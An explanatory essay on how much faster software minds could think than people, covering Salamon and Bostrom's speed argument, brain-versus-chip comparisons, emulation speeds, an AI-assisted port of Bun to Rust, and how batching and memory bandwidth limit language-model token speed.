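# The speed advantage of software minds, and whether software or hardware is the bottleneck

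## The argument from speed and what its terms mean

The speed advantage of software minds is the advantage an artificial intelligence would have over people if it could do the same intellectual work in much less time. Nobody can replace a person's neurons with faster ones, but a program's owner can speed it up by moving it to a faster computer. Writers on AI have discussed this difference since at least the 1980s, mostly for how it would affect the pace of events. Researchers who thought a hundred times faster than people could do a century of thinking in a year, and everyone else would have only that year to respond.

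The size of the initial speed advantage depends on whether AI lacks computing power or an idea. If it lacks computing power, the first human-level AI (AI able to do intellectual work about as well as skilled humans) will appear as soon as some computer can barely run it, and it may well be slower than a person. If it lacks an idea, computers may have become far more powerful than necessary by the time somebody has the idea, so the first human-level AI could be fast from its first day.

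### The argument in steps

Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short abstract from 2011, joined these two thoughts into one argument. Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They gave four reasons why AI might improve quickly after reaching human level. Three are that people can copy software, that they can edit and test it quickly, and that an AI good at AI design could improve itself. The reason they put first is speed:

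1. Biological minds run at a fixed rate.
2. A software mind can move to any available hardware, so it can think faster when faster hardware comes along.
3. AI is software-limited: researchers lack algorithms and insights, and they have enough hardware already.
4. Therefore, by the time the software arrives, there may be hardware able to run it at far more than human speed.

The claim that brains run at a fixed rate rests on physics and biology, and it is the safest part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that neurons fire only about a hundred times per second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. Billions of neurons can work in parallel during that second, but they cannot increase the number of sequential steps.

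Moving software between machines is an engineering matter, and there is little to dispute here either. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), starts from the fact that engineers know an AI's complete code, so any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run it. Operators can speed that computer up, slow it down or halt it for as long as they like, and they can copy the program and everything in its memory.

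Whether the program also thinks faster on newer hardware is a harder engineering question. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, pointed out that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from doing many things at once rather than doing each one faster. A mind whose work can't be split into parts that run at the same time might gain little from such hardware.

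The remaining claim, that AI is software-limited, is a forecast that sufficient hardware will arrive before the software. Salamon and Bostrom said that most AI researchers of the day suspected this, but they cited no survey. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that devising the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He considered the reverse case, a human-equivalent mind running slowly on weaker hardware, far-fetched. Yudkowsky took that case more seriously. He thought an agency that used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning might end up with an AI whose overall thinking was slower than a human's.

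Salamon and Bostrom say that their general case for rapid improvement does not depend on Moore's law, the long-running trend toward denser and cheaper chips. Their argument about speed depends more on hardware. It requires either an existing surplus of computing power or hardware that keeps improving while the software is missing, and it requires that the surplus be used for speed. For the final step they cite Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). In a blog summary of that work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg called the surplus a "hardware overhang" and noted that its owners could run the AI faster, run a bigger version, or run many copies. Only the first use produces a mind that thinks faster than a human.

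### Speed, copies, throughput and quality

People use "faster" for several quantities that can vary independently. *Serial speed* is how fast one running instance of a program completes steps that must happen in order. *Parallel copies* are instances of the same program running at the same time. *Throughput* is the total work that all instances do per unit of time. *Quality* of thought refers to which problems a mind can solve at all, however long it has.

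Suppose a person has two jobs. One is a mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, each of which uses the result of the step before, and the other is a pile of 1,000 unrelated letters. Each step and each letter takes the person an hour.

| Workers | Throughput | The proof | The letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at human speed | 1 item per hour | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One, at ten times human speed | 10 items per hour | 100 hours | 100 hours |
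| 1,000 copies, at human speed | up to 1,000 items per hour | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |

The thousand copies have a hundred times the throughput of the single fast worker, but they finish the proof 900 hours later. While one copy works on a step, the other 999 can't start the next one. They could try different approaches to a hard step, which helps when the difficulty lies in searching, but the steps still have to be done in order. The table also leaves out quality. If step 400 needs an idea that none of these workers could ever have, none of them can finish the proof.

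Katja Grace gives an everyday example in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on a chapter by Bostrom. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. She concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it can do the parts of a job in turn and loses no time to communication. The one possible exception she considers is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but she doubts this matters much because a single fast system could also vary its approach between attempts.

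Recent writers mostly keep these quantities separate when they define the AI they have in mind. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Quality is held fixed, so throughput per researcher replaced rises 900 times, but a chain of thoughts that each depend on the last finishes only 30 times sooner. The 900 figure therefore greatly overstates the speedup on any problem that resembles the proof.

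Some writers use these terms more loosely. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists intelligence, millions of instances and speed as separate properties of a future "powerful AI", and puts the speed at roughly 10 to 100 times human. A few paragraphs later, it says the same systems operate hundreds of times faster than people, and that a "country" of them takes ten cognitive actions for every human one. These figures could describe different things, but the essay does not explain how they fit together.

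### Tokens, forward passes and subjective time

Serial speed and throughput have concrete units in today's language models. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a new token, the computer runs the text so far through all the model's layers, a step called a *forward pass*. Each pass ordinarily yields one token, which the next pass needs as part of its input. A 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens long, so it takes about 1,000 forward passes in a row. Writing it is therefore a serial job, like the proof.

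Serial speed is measured in tokens per second within one answer, and throughput in tokens per second across all the answers a data center is producing at once. An operator can double throughput by buying a second set of the same machines, but no single answer will arrive sooner.

*Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind does, measured by how long a human would need to do the same thinking. In Sotala's example, a mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each of ours. Even a mind that is only 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month of subjective time every year. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes a more extreme case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which somebody runs an uploaded human mind a thousand times faster than the original brain and connects it to a video camera. To that mind, the outside world would appear to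 move a thousand times slower.

In the argument from speed, subjective time refers to how much thinking a program does, whether or not the program experiences anything. A program that does a month's worth of human thinking in a day has had a month of subjective time.

Very large figures of this kind need care because they may add together the thinking of many copies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that AIs could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is only five years old. They note that this relies on running in parallel as well as running fast. For example, 2,000 copies working at 100 times human speed for all five years would do a million years of thinking in total, but each copy would do only 500 years' worth, which is the longest continuous line of thought any one copy could follow.

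### Fast minds and better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats fast minds as a separate category, which he calls *speed superintelligence*. Chen's reading notes, *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023), give Bostrom's definition as a mind that has every intellectual ability a person has but works much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it does. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

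The arithmetic is about right. At a 10,000-fold speedup, four hours is equivalent to 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, which is more than a thesis usually takes. At a million-fold speedup, eight hours is equivalent to a little over 900 calendar years. But the thesis would have to require only reading and thinking, because faster thought would not shorten a six-month experiment.

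Bostrom also described two other forms of superintelligence. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In the terms above, the collective form relies on copies and the quality form on better thinking.

Vinge had already doubted that speed could substitute for quality. He called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity", but he had little doubt that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would talk his way out. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the answer might be different if the dog's mind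 were cleverly rewired.

Yudkowsky gives a human version of the dog example. He supposes that some people cannot understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would eventually contain correct linear algebra, but the person would understand it no better than before.

Both examples show that extra time does not supply a missing ability. They are weaker objections to Salamon and Bostrom than they may seem, because the argument from speed starts with a human-level mind, and human-level minds have built up a great deal of knowledge when they had the time. Yudkowsky himself holds that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time, in the sense of discoveries that had to come one after another. A mind that could fit a thousand years of such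 thinking into a few months would matter enormously even if it never had a thought beyond human ability. But a human population also includes people with different talents and learns from the world as it goes, so a single accelerated mind might get stuck on problems that a civilization would solve.

Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, imagine millions or billions of human-level AI instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, and find it hard to argue that the result would fall short of superintelligence. By their standard, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Both judgments could be correct, because Vinge was describing one fast mind and they are describing an enormous organization of fast minds. How much the organization could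 do that a single mind couldn't depends on how well many identical minds can make up for one another's gaps, which Genewein and colleagues consider an open research question.

### Two claims about the software bottleneck

People now use the sentence "software is the bottleneck" to make two different claims. The older claim is that missing software delays the first human-level AI and that the hardware would suffice. Salamon and Bostrom's argument depends on this claim, because without it there is no reason to expect spare computing power when the software is ready.

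The newer claim concerns what happens afterwards. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if AI systems could do all the research at an AI company, software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster, even without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the same possibility, partly because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

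Both claims depend on the computing power needed to *run* a human-level mind, but the newer one also depends on the computing power needed to *test* that mind's ideas, because AI researchers learn what works by training models and measuring them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labor can replace computing power. In the baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, which favors the newer claim. In an alternative model that accounted for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale, they were strong complements, so extra thinking without extra chips might achieve little. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

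Either claim could be true without the other. The software might arrive late, when hardware is abundant, and AIs doing research might then think at fifty times human speed but spend most of their subjective time waiting for training runs to finish. Or the first human-level AI might need nearly every chip its makers own and think at a third of human speed. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold each year. If all of that saving went into speed, the slow AI would match human speed after one year and reach nine times human speed after three, on the same chips.

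## How to compare the speed of a brain with the speed of a program

The best-known comparison of brain and computer speed is between the firing rate of neurons and the clock rate of chips. Neurons fire up to a few hundred times per second. A chip's clock, the regular signal that synchronizes its circuits, ticks a billion times per second or more. At 100 firings and a billion ticks per second, the ratio is ten million, and people sometimes conclude that an AI could think ten million times faster than a person.

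### What happens in one clock tick

Ege Erdil objected in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick. His example is the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work whose clock runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks per second. Reading a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next-nearest takes 200 to 350. Language models spend much of their time on matrix multiplications, which combine the input to a layer with that layer's weights. Because of delays in memory and in starting each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds (roughly 6,300 ticks), and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds (roughly 141,000 ticks).

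A forward pass runs many of these multiplications in sequence. Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so one running copy can produce about 50 sequential tokens per second. Each token then takes 28 million clock ticks, which more than cancels the ten-million-fold ratio.

The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the operator uses the chips efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens per second, but the operator would have to split each multiplication among many chips and leave most of their capacity idle. Services on specialized hardware have since run at well over 50 tokens per second.

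A useful piece of thinking also takes a brain longer than the interval between a neuron's firings, as one commenter on the post pointed out. People take about 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, which is enough time for 30 firings at 100 per second. A fair comparison would have to count how many ticks and how many firings go into the same piece of work, and the clock ratio leaves out both numbers.

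Erdil prefers to compare amounts of arithmetic. He takes a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about as many as one H100, the A100's successor. A forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 probably took between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so a brain's worth of arithmetic could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that the models of that time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But arithmetic per second measures throughput, not how long a chain of dependent steps takes. In addition, the brain figure is an estimate of the computing needed to simulate neurons, and another program might produce the same thoughts with far less.

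An engineer who works on chips for running AI models gave a more ambitious reply. He argued that the long delays come from sharing hardware. An H100 has circuits for roughly 560,000 multiplications per clock cycle, so a model with 175 billion weights has to reuse the same circuits for different weights. In a brain, every connection has its own physical hardware. The engineer estimated that if a manufacturer gave every weight its own circuit, the model could run one to two million times faster than a brain, which he assumed to work at one or two thousand cycles per second. The machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

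Erdil answered that light is too slow for this. He imagined 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits on a single chip, which would cover about two square kilometers. Light can cross one kilometer only 300,000 times per second, so the whole chip could run at most 300 times faster than a brain with a thousand cycles per second. The engineer replied that people would build thousands of smaller chips with fast clocks, connected by optical links, rather than one chip with a single clock. Erdil suspected that the delay per token would be about the same, because the signals would still have to cover the distance.

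The engineer's own figures allow a rough check. He allots ten ticks to each layer of a network, so 200 multiplications in a row would take 2,000 ticks, or 1.1 microseconds at the H100's clock rate. The silicon would cover about 310 square meters. If each of 100 layers lay flat in its own square, signals would travel about 180 meters per token, which takes light another 0.6 microseconds. The model would then produce nearly 600,000 tokens per second, around 70,000 times the human rate discussed below. That ratio is far more than 300 but far less than a million, and it's a best case, since real signals travel slower than light in a vacuum. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power.

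Another commenter defended the clock ratio as shorthand for how much brains could be improved on. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter and a brain about 0.01, and engineers have usually been able to turn extra power into extra speed. This is a reasonable argument that some future machine could run a brain's computations much faster than a brain does, but it doesn't show how fast any existing program thinks.

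### Words per minute

Words allow a more direct comparison because people and language models both process them. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, proposed 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought. The number comes from work by Korba, who found that people think at about this rate, in flashes of words instead of complete sentences. Steinhardt chose it partly because reading and listening speeds are similar. At four tokens for every three words, it is about 8 tokens per second.

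Lev McKinney timed language models for Steinhardt in April 2023. He asked each model to count upward from one and separated the initial delay from the steady rate that followed. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced 370 words per minute, almost exactly the human figure. The weaker GPT-3.5 produced about 1,200. Within weeks GPT-4 had sped up to around 540, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, and he gave a 50% chance that the speed would be between half and twenty times that of a human.

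The comparison depends heavily on which human activity is chosen. Korba also estimated that people would need about 4,200 words per minute to expand their flashes of thought into full sentences. The table compares several human rates with that of a model that produces 50 tokens, or 37.5 words, per second.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed of the model relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
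| Quick typing | 60 | 38 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 14 times |
| Reading | 300 | 7.5 times |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 6 times |
| Thinking, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | about half |

Someone can show that the model is much faster than people by choosing typing as the human baseline, or that it is slower by choosing expanded thought. Steinhardt's 380 is a sensible middle value, but a different choice could eliminate any speed advantage smaller than about tenfold.

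A deeper problem is that producing tokens faster doesn't mean thinking faster. In the 2023 tests, a tiny open model called Pythia-70M produced almost 32,000 tokens per minute, about 65 times as many as GPT-4, but it could do hardly any of the things GPT-4 could do. Erdil makes the same point with a calculator, which would count as a faster thinker than GPT-4 if speed were all that mattered. He thinks models generally lose serial speed as they become more general and capable.

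A word from a model may also represent a different amount of work than a word from a person. Models tend to be wordy, and a person may think in an instant what would take a whole sentence to say. But a model's output is often finished text or working code, and people are much slower at writing these than at thinking.

The time a model takes to answer depends on how many tokens it needs as well as how fast it produces them. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds to the token count even though users usually see only the answer or a summary. Suppose a person solves a problem in ten minutes and a model writes 50 tokens per second. If the model solves it with 5,000 tokens, it finishes in 100 seconds and is six times faster than the person. With 30,000 tokens, it takes as long as the person, and with 100,000, it takes 33 minutes.

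### Time to finish the same task

All of this suggests timing whole tasks. One commenter under Erdil's post proposed comparing two systems' times only on problems that both can solve, with the most weight on the hardest of those. By that rule, he thought language models in 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people. He also expected that future AIs might be slower than people on hard problems if they had to search at length for good answers, but still faster on easy ones.

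Another commenter doubted that it made sense to compare models with brains while they did such different things, but expected that AIs would eventually do everything a good startup founder does. The commenter predicted that such an AI would look up tax law, write a job advertisement and redesign a prototype, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where it had to wait for other people. This prediction could be tested by timing an AI and a person on the same tasks.

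Some people in the discussion thought that speed would come automatically. One argued that whenever AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than humans. Erdil's counterexample was chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but ran on a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers had ratings of about 2,400 to 2,500, well below the best humans. According to Erdil, those programs could also have played at the top human level, but only with orders of magnitude more time per move than their opponents.

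Another participant objected that extra time used to help humans more than machines, because strong players examined a few promising lines deeply while programs spread their effort over a rapidly growing number of positions. A home computer of the period might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, which could run out before the program had used all the extra time. The first objection doesn't really count against Erdil's claim, because he was giving the extra time only to the machine. The memory limit does count against it, at least for very long searches. Neither side cited actual games played under those conditions, but the example still shows why the argument from speed needs its assumption about spare hardware.

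A much more recent case is the translation of Bun, a tool that developers use to run JavaScript programs. Until 2026 Bun was written mainly in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Before he accepted the new version, it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The translation introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team later fixed. Sumner works at Anthropic, and no human team did the same job to check his estimate.

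The 33-fold difference between a year and 11 days doesn't measure how much faster Claude thought than an engineer, because as many as 64 instances worked at once. In a typical loop, one instance wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and one applied the corrections.

If all 64 instances had run for the full 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours. Three engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 6,000 hours. On those assumptions, an instance got about a third as much done per hour as an engineer, and the entire speedup came from having more workers and running them around the clock. The real figure per instance was probably higher, because 64 was the peak and the instances sometimes had to wait for the machine. A single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes. But no plausible correction would bring the figure near 33.

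The token counts are consistent with this. The project produced 690 million output tokens, or about 730 per second. That is 11 per second for each of the 64 instances, a little above Steinhardt's figure of 8 for a human. The model surely wrote faster than that while it was writing, since the average would include time spent waiting for tools and tests.

Much of that output went into reasoning, reviewing and rewriting rather than the program itself. The port added about a million lines, so the agents wrote nearly 700 tokens for each line, when a line of code might contain a dozen. At 380 words per minute, three engineers working a combined 6,000 hours would think the equivalent of about 180 million tokens. The agents needed far more, so three agents would have to produce tokens at almost four times the speed of human thought to keep up with three engineers.

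Adding more instances wouldn't have shortened the project in proportion. On the first day of recorded changes, agents added nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. Getting it through the tests on six types of machine took from May 8 to May 14, because the agents had to wait for one round of results before they knew what to fix next. A company can learn from the project how soon it could have the new software, but not how fast one AI programmer works. Measuring that would require giving one instance and one engineer the same job and timing them both.

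### Emulated brains

The speed of a whole brain emulation can be compared exactly with that of a brain by measuring how many seconds of brain activity the program simulates in one second of real time. An accurate emulation takes the same steps as the original brain to reach the same thought, so the comparison doesn't have to account for differences in quality or wordiness. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines a successful emulation in a way that allows its speed to differ from the original's.

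No one has emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists have simulated networks of neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom collected the speeds of these simulations. In a detailed simulation of 22 million neurons, one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. A network of 8 million much simpler neurons ran only ten times slower than real neurons. The largest simulation had 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Most of the simulations they list ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real brains.

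They still expected early emulations to run close to real time. They argued that simulations are slow mainly because researchers choose the largest model their computers can finish in a reasonable time, rather than because of a fixed limit. This is plausible for research simulations, but the first accurate emulation may still be slow. If accuracy requires a certain amount of detail, nobody can shrink the model below that level to speed it up.

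The computing power needed to run a brain model in real time depends on that detail. For a model that tracks only the connections between neurons and when they fire, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. A model that also includes electrical currents within each neuron would need 10<sup>22</sup>. They get this by dividing the brain into 10<sup>15</sup> compartments and updating each one 10,000 times per second, at 1,000 operations per update. Adding the chemistry of metabolism raises the figure to 10<sup>25</sup>. Most experts at their 2007 workshop thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere in this range. A computer that could just run the electrical model at human speed could, in principle, run the simpler model 10,000 times faster, so software minds could gain a large speed advantage if neuroscientists discovered that the simpler model was enough.

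Extra computing power should increase the speed of a brain emulation unusually well, because neurons work in parallel and each one reacts slowly. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At the slow end, the cost eventually stops falling in proportion to speed because of memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but still has to store the whole brain, so slowing it further saves very little once memory is the main expense.

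*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, gives the reasons for the upper figure. Nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second, while circuit boards carry them at least a million times faster, at about half the speed of light. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute a neuron's next firing in the time those circuits take to switch 10,000 times, it would run a million times faster than the brain.

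This argument is better than the usual clock comparison because it includes the number of steps. However, the figure of 10,000 is an assumption, and a complete processor is far slower than the fastest single circuit. At the H100's clock rate, 10,000 ticks take 5.7 microseconds, which reduces the speedup from a million to about 3,500. Hanson also notes that energy and cooling costs could lower the highest affordable speed.

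Hanson's typical emulation runs at only 1,000 times human speed. That speed is appealing partly because emulations like to talk to one another, and signal delays seem longer to a faster mind. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations can meet in virtual reality without noticing a lag if they are within 15 kilometers of each other, which is enough for them to share a city. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 meters.

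## What determines how fast a language model runs

An emulated brain would speed up roughly in proportion to its computing power, but a language model gains much less speed from extra hardware. With ten times as many chips working on one answer, the answer may arrive several times sooner, hardly any sooner, or even later, depending on how many chips were already in use. The reasons lie in how the hardware produces each token.

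### How a model makes one token

Take a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, arranged in 80 layers. This is the size of Llama 3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so the operator has to divide the weights among at least two chips. These chips then make a token as follows:

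1. They convert the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Each chip reads its share of the first layer's weights from its main memory into the circuits that do arithmetic.
3. Each chip multiplies the numbers in the list by its weights and adds up the products.
4. No chip has the complete result yet, so the chips send one another their partial sums. A typical layer has four multiplications in a row, with an exchange after each.
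5. The chips repeat this for the other 79 layers. They can't start a layer early, because its input is the output of the layer before.
6. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

The chip has to read the weights from main memory again for every token because they don't fit in the fast memory next to its circuits. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of this fast memory, and one layer of this model takes up 1.75 gigabytes.

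Each layer also uses information about the earlier text. The chips store some intermediate results for every token so far in the *KV cache*, so they don't have to process the whole text again at each step. They still have to read the cache each time, and it grows as the text gets longer.

A language model reads a user's prompt much faster than it writes an answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can run them through a layer together and use each weight hundreds of times each time they load it from memory. When the model writes, it has to finish the current pass before it has the next token to process.

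### Why reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated how these steps limit a model's speed. He puts an H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its main memory, at 3.3 trillion bytes per second, and its arithmetic speed at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If all 140 gigabytes of weights fit on one chip, reading them would take 42 milliseconds. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, which would take 0.14 milliseconds. Reading would therefore take 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chip would produce about 24 tokens per second with its arithmetic circuits idle almost all the time.

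Other models and chips show the same imbalance. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion weights on an A100. The chip's arithmetic would allow roughly 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory allows only about 145 for a single user. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by the size of the model's weights gives a first estimate of the model's top speed on that chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second. A small model compressed to 4 gigabytes would be limited to 19 tokens per second, which is in the range current phones reach.

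Actual systems often fall well short of the estimate. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights answering one request at a time. Nvidia's modest L4 chip reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The H100 reads memory so quickly that most of the total time came from the short delays as an ordinary processor launched each operation. Systems serving many users at once do better but still fall short. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares public benchmarks with theoretical limits and finds that most setups achieve between 20% and 50% of those limits.

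### Why operators serve many people at once

Once a chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for many users' requests, so operators group requests into batches. With the figures above, reading the weights takes 42 milliseconds, and so does the arithmetic for 300 requests. The chip can do both at the same time, so each of the 300 users gets the same 24 tokens per second as a single user would, while total throughput rises from 24 tokens per second to about 7,000.

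Serving 300 users at once instead of one would cut the cost of a million tokens from about $24 to 8 cents, at Erdil's rental price of two dollars per hour for an H100. In a batch of more than 300, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so every user's answer slows down and the cost per token stops falling. The threshold depends on the chip. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates a threshold of 240 for Google's TPU v5e.

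Many recent models need larger batches because they are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but different requests use different weights, so a growing batch soon uses nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in eight at random, Erdil's formula implies that 20 requests together use 93% of the experts.

In *Reiner Pope* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimates that a leading model of this kind needs a batch of 2,000 to 3,000. He compares the service to a train that departs about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next departure, and the trip takes another 20. This interval is roughly how long a chip needs to read all its memory, and this time has changed little over several generations of chips. One departure every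 20 milliseconds gives each user about 50 tokens per second. At 64 batches per second, a batch size of 2,000 gives a throughput of 128,000 tokens per second and a serial speed of 64 tokens per second for each answer.

Batching works less well for long texts, because users can share the weights but not the KV cache. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 30 billion weights running on 16 TPUs, with 8,192 tokens of earlier text per request. In a batch of four, each token takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, so each user gets up to 400 tokens per second. In a batch of 256, each token takes 21 milliseconds, including 16 to read the caches. Each user then gets only 48 tokens per second, although total throughput rises from 1,600 to about 12,000.

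Erdil calculates that at 100,000 tokens of text, Mistral Large 2 needs 36 gigabytes of cache per request, so the caches of seven requests take up more memory than the model's 244 gigabytes of weights. Models that reason at length can need large caches even when the prompt is short, because their reasoning goes into the cache too.

### Exchanging copies for speed

An operator can shorten the reading time by dividing the weights among more chips, so that each chip has less to read. This lowers utilization, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use. Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that a forward pass can run *k*² times faster if the operator accepts a *k*-fold drop in utilization.

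To see why, suppose that each chip holds a square block of *m* × *m* weights and handles *b* requests at once. For one matrix multiplication it has to do two kinds of work:

- It performs *m*²*b* multiplications, and about as many additions.
- It moves *m*² weights, plus *mb* input numbers and *mb* output numbers.

Suppose the operator chooses *m* and *b* so that arithmetic and data movement take the same time, which keeps the chip fully busy. Dividing both *m* and *b* by *k* leaves each chip with 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic but 1/*k*² as much data to move. The chip does both at once, so the step takes as long as the data movement, which is 1/*k*² of the original time. The arithmetic circuits are busy for only 1/*k* of the shorter step.

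With smaller blocks, *k*² times as many chips share the same matrix, and together they serve 1/*k* as many requests. Each chip therefore supports 1/*k*³ as many running copies, so the operator can exchange *k*³ copies for one instance that runs *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 2, eight copies become one instance at four times the speed, and total throughput falls by half.

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast that models would run at five times human speed in 2030 assumed that operators would make full use of their chips. By his rule with *k* = 5, an operator could run one instance 25 times faster still, or at 125 times human speed, for five times the cost per token. He thought the rule would hold for speedups of at least 100 times. This matters for the argument from speed because someone with many chips could use them to make a model think faster, although whether one fast researcher is worth 125 slower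 ones is a separate question.

He also gave an example with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, but made an arithmetic error. By his own rule, the same chips could run 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. He wrote 360,000 copies, a fifth of the original number, because he divided by *k* instead of *k*³.

The bigger problem is that his rule largely ignores the delay before a message arrives, which he left out on purpose. The rule is based on how much data the chips move and how much arithmetic they do. He mentioned that the delay would eventually stop the speedup and that it was a few microseconds per layer on the clusters of the time.

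### Why there is a fastest possible setup

Erdil asked why nobody sold much faster service if Steinhardt's rule held without limit. He answered that the delay in sending messages between chips becomes a problem much sooner than the rule suggests. Even the shortest message takes about one microsecond to go from one chip to the next, a step called a *hop*. When more chips share the work, each exchange of partial sums needs more hops.

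Erdil's simple model assumes that the chips form a grid and that each exchange takes place along one row or column. With *N* chips, a row has about √*N* members. If they pass their sums around in a ring, everyone has the full result after 2(√*N* − 1) hops. The total time per token is then

*t* = 2*D*(√*N* − 1) + *R*/*N*

*R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. *D* is the product of the number of layers, the number of exchanges per layer and the duration of a hop. As the operator adds chips, the second term shrinks, as in Steinhardt's rule, where *k*² times as many chips make a pass *k*² times faster. The first term grows and eventually becomes the larger of the two.

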